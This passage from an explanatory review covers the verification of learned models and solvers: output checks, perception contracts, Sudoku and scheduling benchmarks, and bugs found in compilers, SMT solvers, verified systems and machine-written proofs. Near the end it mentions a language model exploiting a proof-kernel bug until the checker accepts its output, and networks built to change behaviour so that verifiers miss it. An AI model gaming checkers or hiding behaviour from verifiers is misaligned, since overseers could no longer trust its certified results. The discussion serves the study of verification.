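Predictions that are slightly too high therefore do little harm, but those that are too low always fail the check. So when Baruah and colleagues trained the network, they multiplied errors on the low side by 100 before squaring them.

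For four tasks, the check lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 82.7% and removed every unsafe acceptance. The system accepted 74.1% of the safe task sets. When the researchers changed how they generated the tasks, this distribution shift reduced accuracy after the check to 66.1%, but the system still couldn't accept an unsafe set. Refusing a task is safe, however, only if the machine can manage without it.

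The practical benefit is a predictable running time. On one small computer, the exact calculation took almost 70 ms in the worst case, while the network with its check always took less than 1 ms. On average, though, the exact calculation was faster. The network makes sense mainly for a machine that has to decide within a fixed time, while running, whether it can take on another task.

This arrangement works only for some problems. The checking program has to be fast, or there would be no point in using a network. The arrangement can therefore cover every safe system only if the question "is this system safe?" belongs to NP, as it does with fixed priorities. If the question lies outside NP, some safe systems have no evidence that can be checked quickly, so no network could produce it, however well trained.

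Earliest-deadline-first scheduling is almost certainly in this second position, because deciding whether a system is safe under it is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no network did as well on it as on fixed priorities, with 2.1% unsafe acceptances, but Baruah and colleagues could not turn its answers into proofs. Some systems may still have short evidence of safety, and a checker could accept those, but it would have to refuse an unknown share of the others.

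### Perception contracts

The checks described so far start from numbers that somebody supplies, such as run times or the distance to another aircraft. A shuttle with a camera has to estimate the distance to a fallen tree from an image, and no simple program can check that estimate. A perception contract separates the proof about the controller from the evidence about the camera. It sets a limit on the vision system's error in each situation, and engineers prove that the controller is safe as long as the error stays within that limit.

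At 20 m/s, the shuttle needs 50 metres to react and stop. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 60 metres. The shuttle is safe only if the estimate is below 60 metres whenever the true distance is below 50. An overestimate of 9 metres is therefore harmless when the tree is 49 metres away, but an overestimate of 12 is not. When the tree is 200 metres away, no error in the estimate is dangerous yet. The proof establishes these limits without referring to pixels, and it holds for any vision system that stays within them. A system that misses the tree violates the contract, because the controller acts as if the road were clear.

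Engineers still have to show that the vision system respects the limits. They run it on example images for which they know the true distance, taken from recorded drives or a simulator, and compare its errors with the limits. Angello Astorga, Chiao Hsieh and colleagues, who introduced perception contracts in 2023, derived theirs from finite sets of images. Their test cases were an electric vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops.

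The resulting proof depends on a statistical assumption. Testing 299 independent images without a failure supports the same claim as the 299 timed crossings did, that the failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The proof about the controller does not improve that figure. The contract is still useful because it reduces a vague question about whether the whole vehicle is safe to a measurable one about the camera. It also helps engineers decide what to test. For this shuttle, they need many images of trees about 50 metres away and hardly any of trees at 200 metres.

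### Statements without a formula

Engineers can't replace these samples with a proof about the vision network, and the main reason is not its size. Francobaldi and Lombardi write the properties they prove in the form

$$\forall x:\; Q(x) \Rightarrow R(f(x)) ,$$

where $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the network's output, $Q$ describes the situation and $R$ describes what the output must be. For ACAS Xu, $Q$ is a short list of inequalities on distance, angles and speeds, and $R$ requires an advisory other than "clear of conflict". "The network never misses an advisory in this region" is therefore an exact statement about five numbers, and a verifier can prove or refute it.

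For a camera, $R$ is just as easy to write: the network must report a pedestrian. But $Q$ would have to be true of every image that contains a pedestrian and of no other. The input is a list of perhaps a million brightness values, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the lists showing a person in a raincoat, a child behind a parked car or someone pushing a bicycle. A correct formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector that engineers could use in place of the network. They could use a second network as $Q$, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

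Verifiers of image networks therefore prove a narrower property, that the network's answer for one photograph labelled by a person stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof does not cover larger changes to the photograph, and a pedestrian who takes a single step can change thousands of pixels by far more than the limit. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave such robustness properties out of their method because real robustness depends on which images occur in use, and engineers usually have no description of that distribution.

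ACAS Xu partly shares this problem, because its five inputs come from sensors and the proof covers only what the network does with them. If a sensor reports an approaching aircraft at 5,000 feet when it is actually at 1,600, the input lies outside the region that the proof covers, and the network may report "clear of conflict" without violating the property. But engineers can measure the distance independently and state the sensor's error in feet, whereas for a pedestrian detector they have to rely on people looking at the images.

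## Experiments that compare solvers with learned models

Researchers can compare solvers and networks directly only on problems whose rules can be written down, and they have often used Sudoku. Each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so any other completed board breaks a rule or changes a given digit. The share of completed boards that are wrong is therefore also the share that violate a constraint.

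### Sudoku with fewer given digits

Kong and colleagues base much of their case for solvers on tests where systems trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits had to solve puzzles with 17 to 34, which are usually harder. SATNet is a network that contains an approximate logic solver and learns the rules from solved puzzles. It solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it was trained on, but only 3.2% of the harder ones. AKOrN, the best of the purely learned systems, is a network of simulated oscillators that influence one another until they settle into an answer. It solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles.

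In a third system, NeurASP, a network only reads images of the given digits, and a solver that already has the rules completes the board. Every board it completes satisfies all the constraints for the digits as the network read them. NeurASP needed 25 training examples, while an earlier network that had to learn the rules from solved puzzles needed 216,000. Kong and colleagues accept that the two networks had different jobs, but they regard this as the advantage of the method, since developers who can write the rules down don't have to train a network to learn them.

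The solver's guarantee applies only to the puzzle as read. Puzzles of the familiar kind have about 36 given digits on average, so a network that reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time would read all 36 correctly in only about 83% of puzzles. After a misreading, the solver may find that the puzzle has no solution, which reveals the error, or it may correctly solve a different puzzle. Learned components can help correct these errors. Konathala and colleagues placed a network with their CASPER layer between the digit reader and a conventional solver, and it recovered from almost 95% of the reading errors.

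Kong and colleagues took most of their figures from earlier papers, and some of their comparisons are weaker than the one about Sudoku. For mathematical proofs, they compare a system that solves about 53% of problems in a single attempt with another that solves 95% by searching and checking every step. These are different systems, so the checking can't account for the whole difference. For computer code, they count unit tests as a verifier, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

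Their figure for language models is also out of date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, solved 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants. These have additional rules, so the score isn't comparable with AKOrN's, and it is little evidence of what newer models can do.

### A test that could refute the argument

Kong and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a purely neural system broke the rules on fewer than 1% of puzzles in a test registered in advance, using puzzles unlike those in training. The system couldn't call a solver or a checker, and its developers couldn't build the rules into its structure. AKOrN broke the rules on 10.5% of puzzles, and Kong and colleagues argue that more computing time can't eliminate the remaining violations.

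Two other groups have come much closer on the same puzzles. The table includes their results and shows how many times each system ran on a puzzle before giving its final answer.

| System | Runs per puzzle | How it chose among runs | Boards right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | 1 | no choice | 51.7 |
| AKOrN | 4,096 | lowest energy | 89.5 |
| AKOrN | 4,096 | highest confidence | 94.4 |
| Cellular automaton | 1 | no choice | 66.1 |
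| Cellular automaton | 2,048 | highest confidence | 98.5 |

Each run starts from different random values, so the runs can end with different boards. AKOrN's developers kept the board with the lowest "energy", a score that tends to fall as the oscillators settle. Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026), in *C-voting*, used the same trained network but kept the board with the highest average confidence across its squares. The cellular automaton, from Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, is a network in which each square repeatedly updates itself using only information from its immediate neighbours. It gets 1.5% of boards wrong, just above the 1% limit.

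These results weaken another claim by Kong and colleagues, that extra computing provides no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Choosing boards by the automaton's confidence raised accuracy considerably, so confidence evidently provides some information. But it doesn't prove an answer correct, because the board with the highest confidence was wrong in 1.5% of puzzles.

Checking all 2,048 boards against the rules would solve at least as many puzzles as choosing the network's most confident board. That board would pass the check whenever it was right, and sometimes the check would find a correct board that the network was less confident in. Kong and colleagues put the time for one check at under a microsecond, so checking every board would take at most about 2 milliseconds. If no board passed, the user would know that the system had failed on that puzzle.

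For the same reason, the case for checking every schedule would be just as strong if a network stayed under the 1% limit. A violation rate of 0.9% would refute the prediction that Kong and colleagues make about neural systems, but a railway operator with 10,000 schedules a day would still send out 90 that broke a rule.

### Small networks on very hard puzzles

Networks have improved even more on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 for training and 422,786 for testing. Most of the successful networks are small and recursive, meaning they apply the same few layers repeatedly to improve a draft answer. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced one with 5 million parameters that solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for its predecessor. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), Glass, Zhang and Swoboda report that a later version reached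 98.75% by choosing among many parallel runs.

Such networks don't always learn the rules. Glass and colleagues trained a plainer version that solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles.

A network may also produce a wrong board because it needed more time. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) let two trained networks that normally stop after 16 steps continue to 512. On 1,000 hard puzzles, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one network and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. The first network's internal values changed much less once it had found the solution, but kept changing on the puzzles it never solved. A developer could treat continued change as a signal to withhold an answer, although that signal would be statistical and have its own error rate.

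In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026), a network solved 99.90% of the test puzzles with a single run per puzzle. At every step, the network replaces all the squares that weren't given with random noise and works out the board again, using a separate memory of its progress. Without the noise, the same network solved only 49.39%. The result doesn't meet the refutation test, because the training and test puzzles come from the same collection. The network's structure also contains part of the rules, since each square receives information only from squares in its own row, column or box.

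*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) reports the highest score, with its system solving all 422,786 test puzzles after training on 1,000 solved ones. The system learns which combinations of digits never occur in solved puzzles and treats them as forbidden. If a board contains a forbidden combination, the pressure against it grows until one of its digits changes. The system stops only when the board contains none of the combinations it has learned to forbid.

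If this result holds up, the system is closer to a constraint solver with learned rules than to an ordinary network. Like a solver, it can run out of time, and about 0.01% of the puzzles took longer than the planned limit. Its answers also cannot be better than the rules it has learned. In a separate experiment, He and Wu trained a network by having it compare boards it generated with solved ones. The network learned 98.6% of the 7,290 pairwise prohibitions in Sudoku, yet every board it then generated was valid. The missing prohibitions did no harm because the network's own boards never violated them, but they could matter if it received boards from elsewhere.

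Even a perfect score on 422,786 puzzles is only statistical evidence. By the $3/n$ rule, it shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 7 in a million for puzzles of the same kind. That rate would be excellent for a timetable program, but the bound doesn't cover puzzles from a different source. Checking each answer directly takes less than a microsecond and works for puzzles from any source.

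None of these networks is a practical way to solve Sudoku. Kong and colleagues report that Tdoku, a conventional solver, takes about 2.7 microseconds for a typical puzzle and 42 for the hardest. The cellular automaton needs about 24 trillion arithmetic operations per puzzle to score 98.5%. Kong and colleagues estimate that one run of a network takes about 10 milliseconds. Their system, which tries a network first and keeps a solver as a backup, would therefore be slower on Sudoku than the solver alone. The system makes sense only for larger problems, where the solver may take too long.

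### Routes and schedules with time limits

In a standard test of delivery routing, a vehicle has to visit 100 customers, each within a certain time window. Kong and colleagues report that an established pair of learned methods produced infeasible routes in 38.22% of cases. A newer method reduced this to 6.96%, and another, which improves each route in up to ten steps, reduced it to 0.03%. At that rate, a company planning 10,000 routes a day would get about three infeasible ones. A check would find them, but the company would need another way to plan them.

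Factories often have maximum time lags, which require one operation to start within a certain time after another. Suppose a heated part leaves a furnace at minute 20 and must enter a press by minute 25, before it cools. At minute 18, the press is free, and a learned scheduler gives it another job that takes 10 minutes. That assignment breaks no rule when it is made, but it keeps the press busy until minute 28, so the heated part will miss its deadline. *SLAB* (2026), a study of factories that make building modules, points out that checking each step separately can't prevent such dead ends.

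Marvin Brune and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal tested how much a neural network can do under rules of this kind before it needs a solver. Their institute describes the work in *When does learning stop, and exact search have to take over?* (Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation, 2026). The network builds a complete schedule, and a solver then repairs only the operations involved in a violation. Training penalises the network for relying on the solver, so it learns to need fewer repairs. Its schedules needed the solver up to 20% less often than those from common scheduling rules of thumb, and 12% less often than those from a strong search method.

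On large problems unlike those in training, the combined system produced a feasible schedule 96% of the time, compared with 90% for an exact solver alone. The exact solver probably ran out of time in the other 10% of cases instead of breaking a rule, so the network's advantage was that it left fewer problems without a schedule. The combined system's failures in the remaining 4% of cases are dangerous only if it releases schedules that it can't repair. Brune and colleagues found that the solver was still necessary, because the network didn't learn from its training rewards to anticipate conflicts that appear much later in the schedule.

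Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch, two researchers at Airbus, found an even clearer advantage for solvers in *On the use of ML and LLM for hard scheduling problems*. They studied projects whose tasks share limited resources and have minimum and maximum time lags between them. Even finding a feasible schedule for such a project can be difficult. They trained a network on schedules from the solver CP-SAT to predict the order of the tasks. A conventional program then turned this order into a schedule and tried to repair any violations.

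The network did better than the usual rules for ordering tasks, but the repaired schedules often still failed the final check. On most problems, CP-SAT found a better schedule in less time. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch conclude that there is no point in training a network to imitate a solver that finds very good solutions within milliseconds.

They also asked a language model to write and gradually improve scheduling programs. The programs found feasible schedules for more than half of the small problems used to develop them, but for none of the larger ones. Even when the programs could treat maximum time lags as soft constraints, they still usually failed to find a feasible schedule.

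The network was more useful when each task could be done in several ways, for example by two people in three days or by one person in five. On 257 problems of this type, CP-SAT couldn't match the network's schedule within 30 minutes. But CP-SAT did better in a later test on the 50 largest problems from one collection, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The paper doesn't explain why these results differ. The table shows how long each method took on average to reach its best schedule in the later test, and how much worse that schedule was than the best one any method found.

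| Method | Time (seconds) | Extra cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CP-SAT, best version | 28 | 0.7 |
| CP-SAT, basic version | 42 | 13.5 |
| Network with repair program | 0.9 | 37.6 |
| Simulated annealing, a local search method | 39 | 57.3 |
| Simple ordering rule | 0.004 | 188 |

The network gives a usable schedule in under a second, and CP-SAT finds better ones after a few seconds. An operator who needs one schedule for tomorrow can easily wait a minute, but Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch see a use for the network when many possible scenarios each need a schedule. The gap between the two versions of CP-SAT also matters in such comparisons, because a researcher who tested only the basic version would have underestimated the solver.

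Solvers can also fail to produce any plan. In another test, programs had to pack items into as few containers as possible, and certain items couldn't share a container. With each of two formulations of the task, CP-SAT failed on 26 of 33 problems. A program written by a language model solved all 33, in less than a hundredth of a second on average, with plans within about 0.3% of the best. When Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch gave CP-SAT these plans as a starting point, it had no failures. Another constraint solver had no failures even without them, so the weakness was in CP-SAT with these formulations, not in constraint solving in general.

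### Uncertain durations

In all these experiments, the constraints and the numbers were correct by definition. A benchmark schedule is feasible if it satisfies the benchmark's rules, and no real factory is involved where a missing rule or a wrong running time could hurt someone. The experiments therefore tested whether outputs satisfy the constraints, but not whether the constraints rule out harm or whether the model matches the world. NeurASP comes closest to an exception because it misread some digits.

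In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories*, Hedea (2025) had a solver plan four standard factory problems using fixed task durations, then simulated each plan with random durations. In a test with tight deadlines, plans made without any reward for finishing early missed their deadlines almost every time. Rewarding early completion reduced the misses to between 20% and 30% and made the plans at most 5% longer. The solver treated these deadlines as soft constraints, so some plans may have been late even before any task took longer than expected.

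Hedea then added a method that can guarantee the deadlines. The engineer gives a shortest and a longest duration for each task, and a program checks whether the plan is dynamically controllable. A plan is dynamically controllable if each start time can be chosen, knowing only what has happened so far, so that every deadline is met for all durations within these ranges. If the plan passes, a second program chooses the start times as the work proceeds. The largest problem, with 55 tasks, took less than two minutes, including 500 simulated runs.

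The guarantee requires later deadlines. Suppose a job consists of three tasks that normally take 10 minutes each but can take from 5 to 15. The job normally takes 30 minutes, but the factory has to allow 45 because all three tasks might take 15.

Hedea also gives a formula for the extra time needed, based on the differences between the shortest and longest durations. The formula predicted the experimental results well, but it can't be right in general. If two jobs need the same machine and always take 10 minutes each, their durations don't vary, so the formula adds no extra time. Yet the jobs can't both finish by minute 10, because one has to wait for the other. An engineer should therefore rely on the check of the finished plan rather than the formula.

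The simulated durations came from the same ranges that the check had assumed, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when a task takes longer than its stated maximum. On the shuttle line, B took 13 minutes to cross instead of the expected 10. A range of 9 to 11 minutes would not have prevented the collision. A range of 7 to 13, with the usual 2-minute margin, would have delayed C until minute 18, exactly as long as it needed to wait. But an operator who didn't know about B's speed limit would have had no reason to choose the wider range, and the narrower one would have seemed wide enough based on every other crossing.

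## Errors found in solvers, proofs and verified software

The shuttles collided even though the solver worked correctly, because nobody had entered B's speed limit. Real solvers sometimes make errors. They can run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a proof that a method is sound doesn't rule out an error in the program that implements it. The proof can also be wrong, even after reviewers have approved it. Researchers have looked for both kinds of error by attacking software that its developers described as exact or proved.

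### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, so an error in the compiler can make a correct program misbehave. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built a tool that writes random programs, each with only one permitted result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. Any difference meant there was an error in a compiler, so they did not need to know the right answer in advance.

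"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had used the Coq theorem prover (now called Rocq) to prove that its translations behave as the original programs do.

The errors in CompCert lay outside what the proof covered. Some were in an unverified part that processes source code before the verified part runs. Another occurred because the formal description of the processor left out the limit on a 16-bit number in one instruction. CompCert produced −44,432, when the lowest possible value was −32,768. The assembler rejected the instruction, so this error did no harm.

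Yang and colleagues then tested the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations, which was true of no other compiler they tested. The stage that rearranges a program to make it faster had many errors in the other compilers but none in CompCert. Because they tested all the compilers with the same tool, this is good evidence that the proof had removed a kind of error that ordinary development leaves behind.

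### Verified systems and their surroundings

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, although all three systems came with machine-checked proofs.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
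| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Verdi's proof assumed that a command would reach the server as the client had sent it. The unverified code that packed commands into messages mishandled some characters, so a client could insert an extra command. In another case, a server that crashed while replacing its saved data could lose that data. Because of one of the errors in the verification tools, IronFleet's build program could accept code as verified after the prover had crashed.

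The study had no comparison group of unverified systems, so it can't show how many bugs the proofs prevented. But errors in such protocols are common even in mature unverified systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified ones. The tests they wrote for the boundary between verified and unverified code automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers who have proved part of a system can therefore concentrate their tests on that boundary.

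### Wrong answers and crashes

Many verification tools, including IronFleet's, rely on SMT solvers, which determine whether any values can make a formula true. The formula may combine logic with numbers, text and other data. To prove that a system is safe, a tool typically uses the solver to check whether an unsafe case exists. If the solver crashes, the engineer knows there is no proof. If it wrongly reports an unsafe case, the engineer can test that case and see that it is harmless. If it wrongly reports that no unsafe case exists, the engineer has a false proof and no case to test.

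Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to provoke failures. Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su used it in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020) to look for wrong answers. They combined two formulas with the same known answer into one that must also have that answer. For example, $x > 3$ and $y < 2$ each have solutions. If $z$ stands for $x + y$, then $x$ can be replaced with $z - y$. The combined formula, $z - y > 3$ and $y < 2$, must also have a solution, such as $z = 5$ and $y = 1$, so a solver that reports none is wrong.

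In four months this method exposed 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two of the leading SMT solvers. Of these, 29 produced wrong answers, and the rest included crashes. The developers had fixed 41 by the time the paper appeared. In a second study, Winterer and colleagues swapped operators in existing formulas, for example replacing "greater than" with "less than". The developers confirmed another 819 bugs, but that total includes crashes and other faults as well as wrong answers, so it is a poor guide to how many false proofs the solvers could have produced. Neither study gives a failure rate for everyday use, because the researchers chose formulas that were likely to cause trouble.

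Wout Vanroose and colleagues applied fuzzing to constraint programming in *Mutational Fuzz Testing for Constraint Modeling Systems* (2024). They found bugs in the solvers and in the software that translates a user's constraints into a form the solver accepts. If the translation changed the shuttle operator's 12 minutes to 2, a checker that read the translated constraints would pass a timetable with a 2-minute gap. The checker should therefore read the rules as the operator wrote them.

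### Large constants and small tolerances

Some solvers deliberately accept slight violations of their constraints. Integer programming expresses a problem as linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, often 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The usual solvers calculate with rounded decimals, so they can't require exact equality. By default, the commercial solver Gurobi treats any value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole.

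Suppose a pipe has a valve that must stay closed while somebody repairs the pipe. Let $y$ be 1 if the valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and let $x$ be the flow in litres per minute. Engineers often link the two with a large constant:

$$x \le 1{,}000{,}000\,y .$$

If $y$ is exactly 0, the flow must be 0. But the solver may set $y$ to 0.00001, which counts as 0, and the inequality then permits 10 litres per minute. The plan lists the valve as closed but has water flowing through it. If the pipe can carry only 500 litres per minute, the engineer can use 500 as the constant, and the inequality then permits at most 0.005 litres per minute.

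Schedulers use the same device to choose an order. Let $b$ and $c$ be the start times of shuttles B and C, and let $y$ be 1 if C goes after B. The rule about opposing shuttles then becomes

$$c - b \ge 12 - M(1-y) ,$$

where $M$ is large enough to switch the rule off when C goes first. With $M$ at 1,000,000 and $y$ at 0.99999, the required gap drops from 12 minutes to 2, and the shuttles meet head-on. If all starts lie between minutes 0 and 15, an $M$ of 27 is enough, and the same tolerance shortens the gap by less than a fiftieth of a second.

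A checker that subtracts the start times would catch the 2-minute gap. Engineers can also avoid the problem by using a solver that accepts only whole numbers, such as CP-SAT, or one that calculates with exact fractions. William Cook and colleagues built an exact solver for integer programming in 2013 and found it only moderately slower than a comparable ordinary one.

Some rounding errors are too small to be dangerous. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi six equations with six unknown angles and compared its answer with IBEX's, a solver that returns intervals guaranteed to contain a solution. Three of Gurobi's angles fell outside the intervals, but by no more than about 0.00000000000003 radians. Gurobi isn't guaranteed to be that accurate, and few machines could use that much accuracy.

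### A timing proof that was wrong

An error in a published proof can go unnoticed longer than one in a program, because a program may crash and reveal the error. The computers in a car, including those that control the engine and brakes, exchange messages over a shared line called the Controller Area Network (CAN). Whenever the line is free, the waiting message with the highest priority is sent, and no other message can interrupt it.

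In 1994, Ken Tindell, Alan Burns and others adapted response-time analysis, a method already used for processors, to calculate the longest delay of each message on a Controller Area Network (CAN). More than 200 papers cited the work, and manufacturers used commercial tools based on it to design the networks in millions of cars. In 2007, Burns, Robert Davis and two colleagues refuted the analysis in *Controller Area Network (CAN) Schedulability Analysis: Refuted, Revisited and Revised*.

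Their counterexample uses only three messages, A, B and C, listed from highest to lowest priority. Each occupies the line for 1 ms. A becomes ready every 2.5 ms, and B and C every 3.5 ms. C must finish within 3.25 ms. If all three become ready at time 0, the line carries them as follows.

| Time on the line (ms) | Message | Ready at (ms) | Response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A | 0 | 1 |
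| 1–2 | B | 0 | 2 |
| 2–3 | C | 0 | 3 |
| 3–4 | A | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4–5 | B | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5–6 | A | 5 | 1 |
| 6–7 | C | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The old analysis covered only the first C, which finishes in time, so the network passed. The second C takes 3.5 ms and misses its deadline. On a processor that can interrupt its tasks, a task's first run after all tasks become ready at once is its slowest, provided that each task must finish before it is next due. On the CAN line, however, A's second message becomes ready at 2.5 ms and has to wait for the first C to finish, which delays everything behind it, including the next C.

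The corrected method checks every copy of a message sent until the line has cleared its backlog. The old formula was still safe for any message if at least one lower-priority message was as long or longer, provided that deadlines didn't exceed periods. The mistake therefore mattered mainly for low-priority messages on busy networks, such as the one in the example, where the line is busy 97% of the time. This limits the number of cars it could have affected, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the calculation to identify them.

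Researchers responded partly by having computers check timing proofs. In 2016, Felipe Cerqueira, Felix Stutz and Björn Brandenburg introduced Prosa, a library of such proofs that Coq verifies line by line. In 2019, Pascal Fradet and colleagues presented CertiCAN, which uses a Coq proof to certify the results of a commercial CAN tool, so a manufacturer can keep its fast tool and still detect a wrong result. People still have to read the definitions, because Coq would accept a correct proof about the wrong network, such as one where messages can interrupt each other.

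### Rounding in neural network verifiers

Verifiers that prove properties of neural networks calculate upper and lower bounds on a network's output, so rounding can affect their conclusions too. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and get 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. A verifier using this arithmetic would confirm that the output stays below 100.5, although the correct sum is 100.8. A sound verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Here that gives an upper bound of 102, which is valid but too high to confirm the 100.5 limit.

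Tsao and Talbot tested four verifiers at a workshop in July 2026 on nine problems from a set of 100 that organisers had prepared for the 2025 verification competition. NeuralSAT and Marabou both found counterexamples for the same six of the nine networks, and Tsao and Talbot's own program, JET, found them for two of those six. The GPU version of PyRAT declared these two networks safe, as did α,β-CROWN in three of its four runs on them.

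This preliminary result doesn't show that verifiers are often wrong. Tsao and Talbot had switched off the phase in which a verifier first searches for counterexamples directly. With that phase on, α,β-CROWN made no errors on the full set in the competition. The search can mask a faulty calculation by finding a counterexample first, but when it finds none, the user still depends on that calculation. Tsao and Talbot plausibly attribute the errors to rounding, though they didn't isolate its effect. PyRAT's version with sound rounding for ordinary processors would have been a good test of this on the same two networks, but it ran out of time on both.

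Sound rounding is slow for now. The version of PyRAT that uses it settled only one of the nine problems within five minutes. JET gave only two answers. Both were correct counterexamples, so it proved no network safe in this test.

A verifier with perfect arithmetic could still miss a problem in a deployed network. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity pointed out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a deployed network rounds its own calculations, and that the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers. They built networks that change their behaviour when they detect such differences, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Such a failure is much less likely to happen by accident, but a supplier could use the method to hide something in a certified network.

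### Proofs for a small checker

With proof logging, a solver writes out a step-by-step certificate like the one described earlier for an infeasible timetable. A separate program checks the certificate, so users don't need to trust all of the solver's code. This checker can be much smaller than the solver because it leaves out the search methods where solver bugs tend to occur.

Proof logging is standard practice for SAT solvers, which handle problems whose variables are all true or false. The logs can be very large. The one Marijn Heule and colleagues produced in 2016 to settle a question about Pythagorean triples took up about 200 terabytes.

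Proof logging is harder to add to constraint solvers, because a propagator may reach in one step a conclusion that takes many elementary steps to justify. Maarten Flippo and colleagues reduced the overhead in *A Multi-Stage Proof Logging Framework to Certify the Correctness of CP Solvers* (2024). Their solver writes only a proof sketch while it runs. Another program then removes the steps that the conclusion doesn't need and fills in the missing details for the checker. Writing the sketch often added less than 10% to the solving time. The later stages take extra time, but they can run after the solver has given its answer if the operator can wait for the check before acting on it.

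The shuttle operator needs a log only when the solver reports that no timetable exists and somebody proposes to loosen a safety rule. If the checker rejects the log, the operator should treat the case like a time-out. With logging, the operator gets no answer instead of a wrong one, and developers get a record of where the reasoning failed.

People still have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on and the translation of their rules into the checker's language. Programmers have proved some checkers correct, which reduces the risk of a faulty checker. Running several checkers also helps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this approach for Lean, a language for proofs whose small checking program, the kernel, exists in versions written in different programming languages. Lean has had bugs, but the article argues that two versions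 are unlikely to share one. Littlewood and Strigini's evidence suggests some caution, because programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance would predict. However, a kernel is far smaller than the programs in those studies and has a much more exact specification.

The checker matters more when a machine writes the proof. The article reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean checked it and expressed full confidence in the result. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a bug in the kernel. A human mathematician would rarely stumble on such a bug, but a program that tries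 millions of variations until the checker accepts one might.

### Machine-written proofs of compiled code

CompCert took years of expert work, but more software could carry a guarantee if proofs took less work to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's language model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. (A library is code that other programs use, for instance to open images.) *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing.

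Each fuzz test feeds random data into an entry point, a place where other programs can call the library, and checks for a crash. According to a news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points can't crash under stated conditions. The proofs total about 180 million lines, a typical one has about 600,000, and Rocq checked them. They cover the compiled instructions rather than the source code, so compiler errors like those Yang and colleagues found can't invalidate them.

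According to РБК-Украина, the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Another was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. A third was in libexpat, a widely used program for reading structured text. Claude repaired errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. The libraries had already been fuzzed, so these bugs are direct evidence that attempting a proof can find errors that random testing misses.

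Anthropic says that the verified software is not free of errors. The proofs cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and only programs that do one thing at a time, include all their code in a single file and run on a RISC-V processor under a model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and personal computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions that the proofs don't cover. Freedom from crashes also doesn't guarantee correct output, since a decompression library could return an empty file every time without crashing.

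The models of the processor and of Linux also need checking. Engineers who recently verified a small operating system found 11 bugs in it and one in the formal description of RISC-V they relied on. The same kind of gap in a formal description let CompCert produce −44,432.

Google DeepMind completed a similar project on the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the compiled program, this time for an Arm processor, with its specification. CompCert's unverified parts have contained bugs, so the article goes too far in calling earlier verified programs such as CompCert practically "bulletproof" against flaws in their code.

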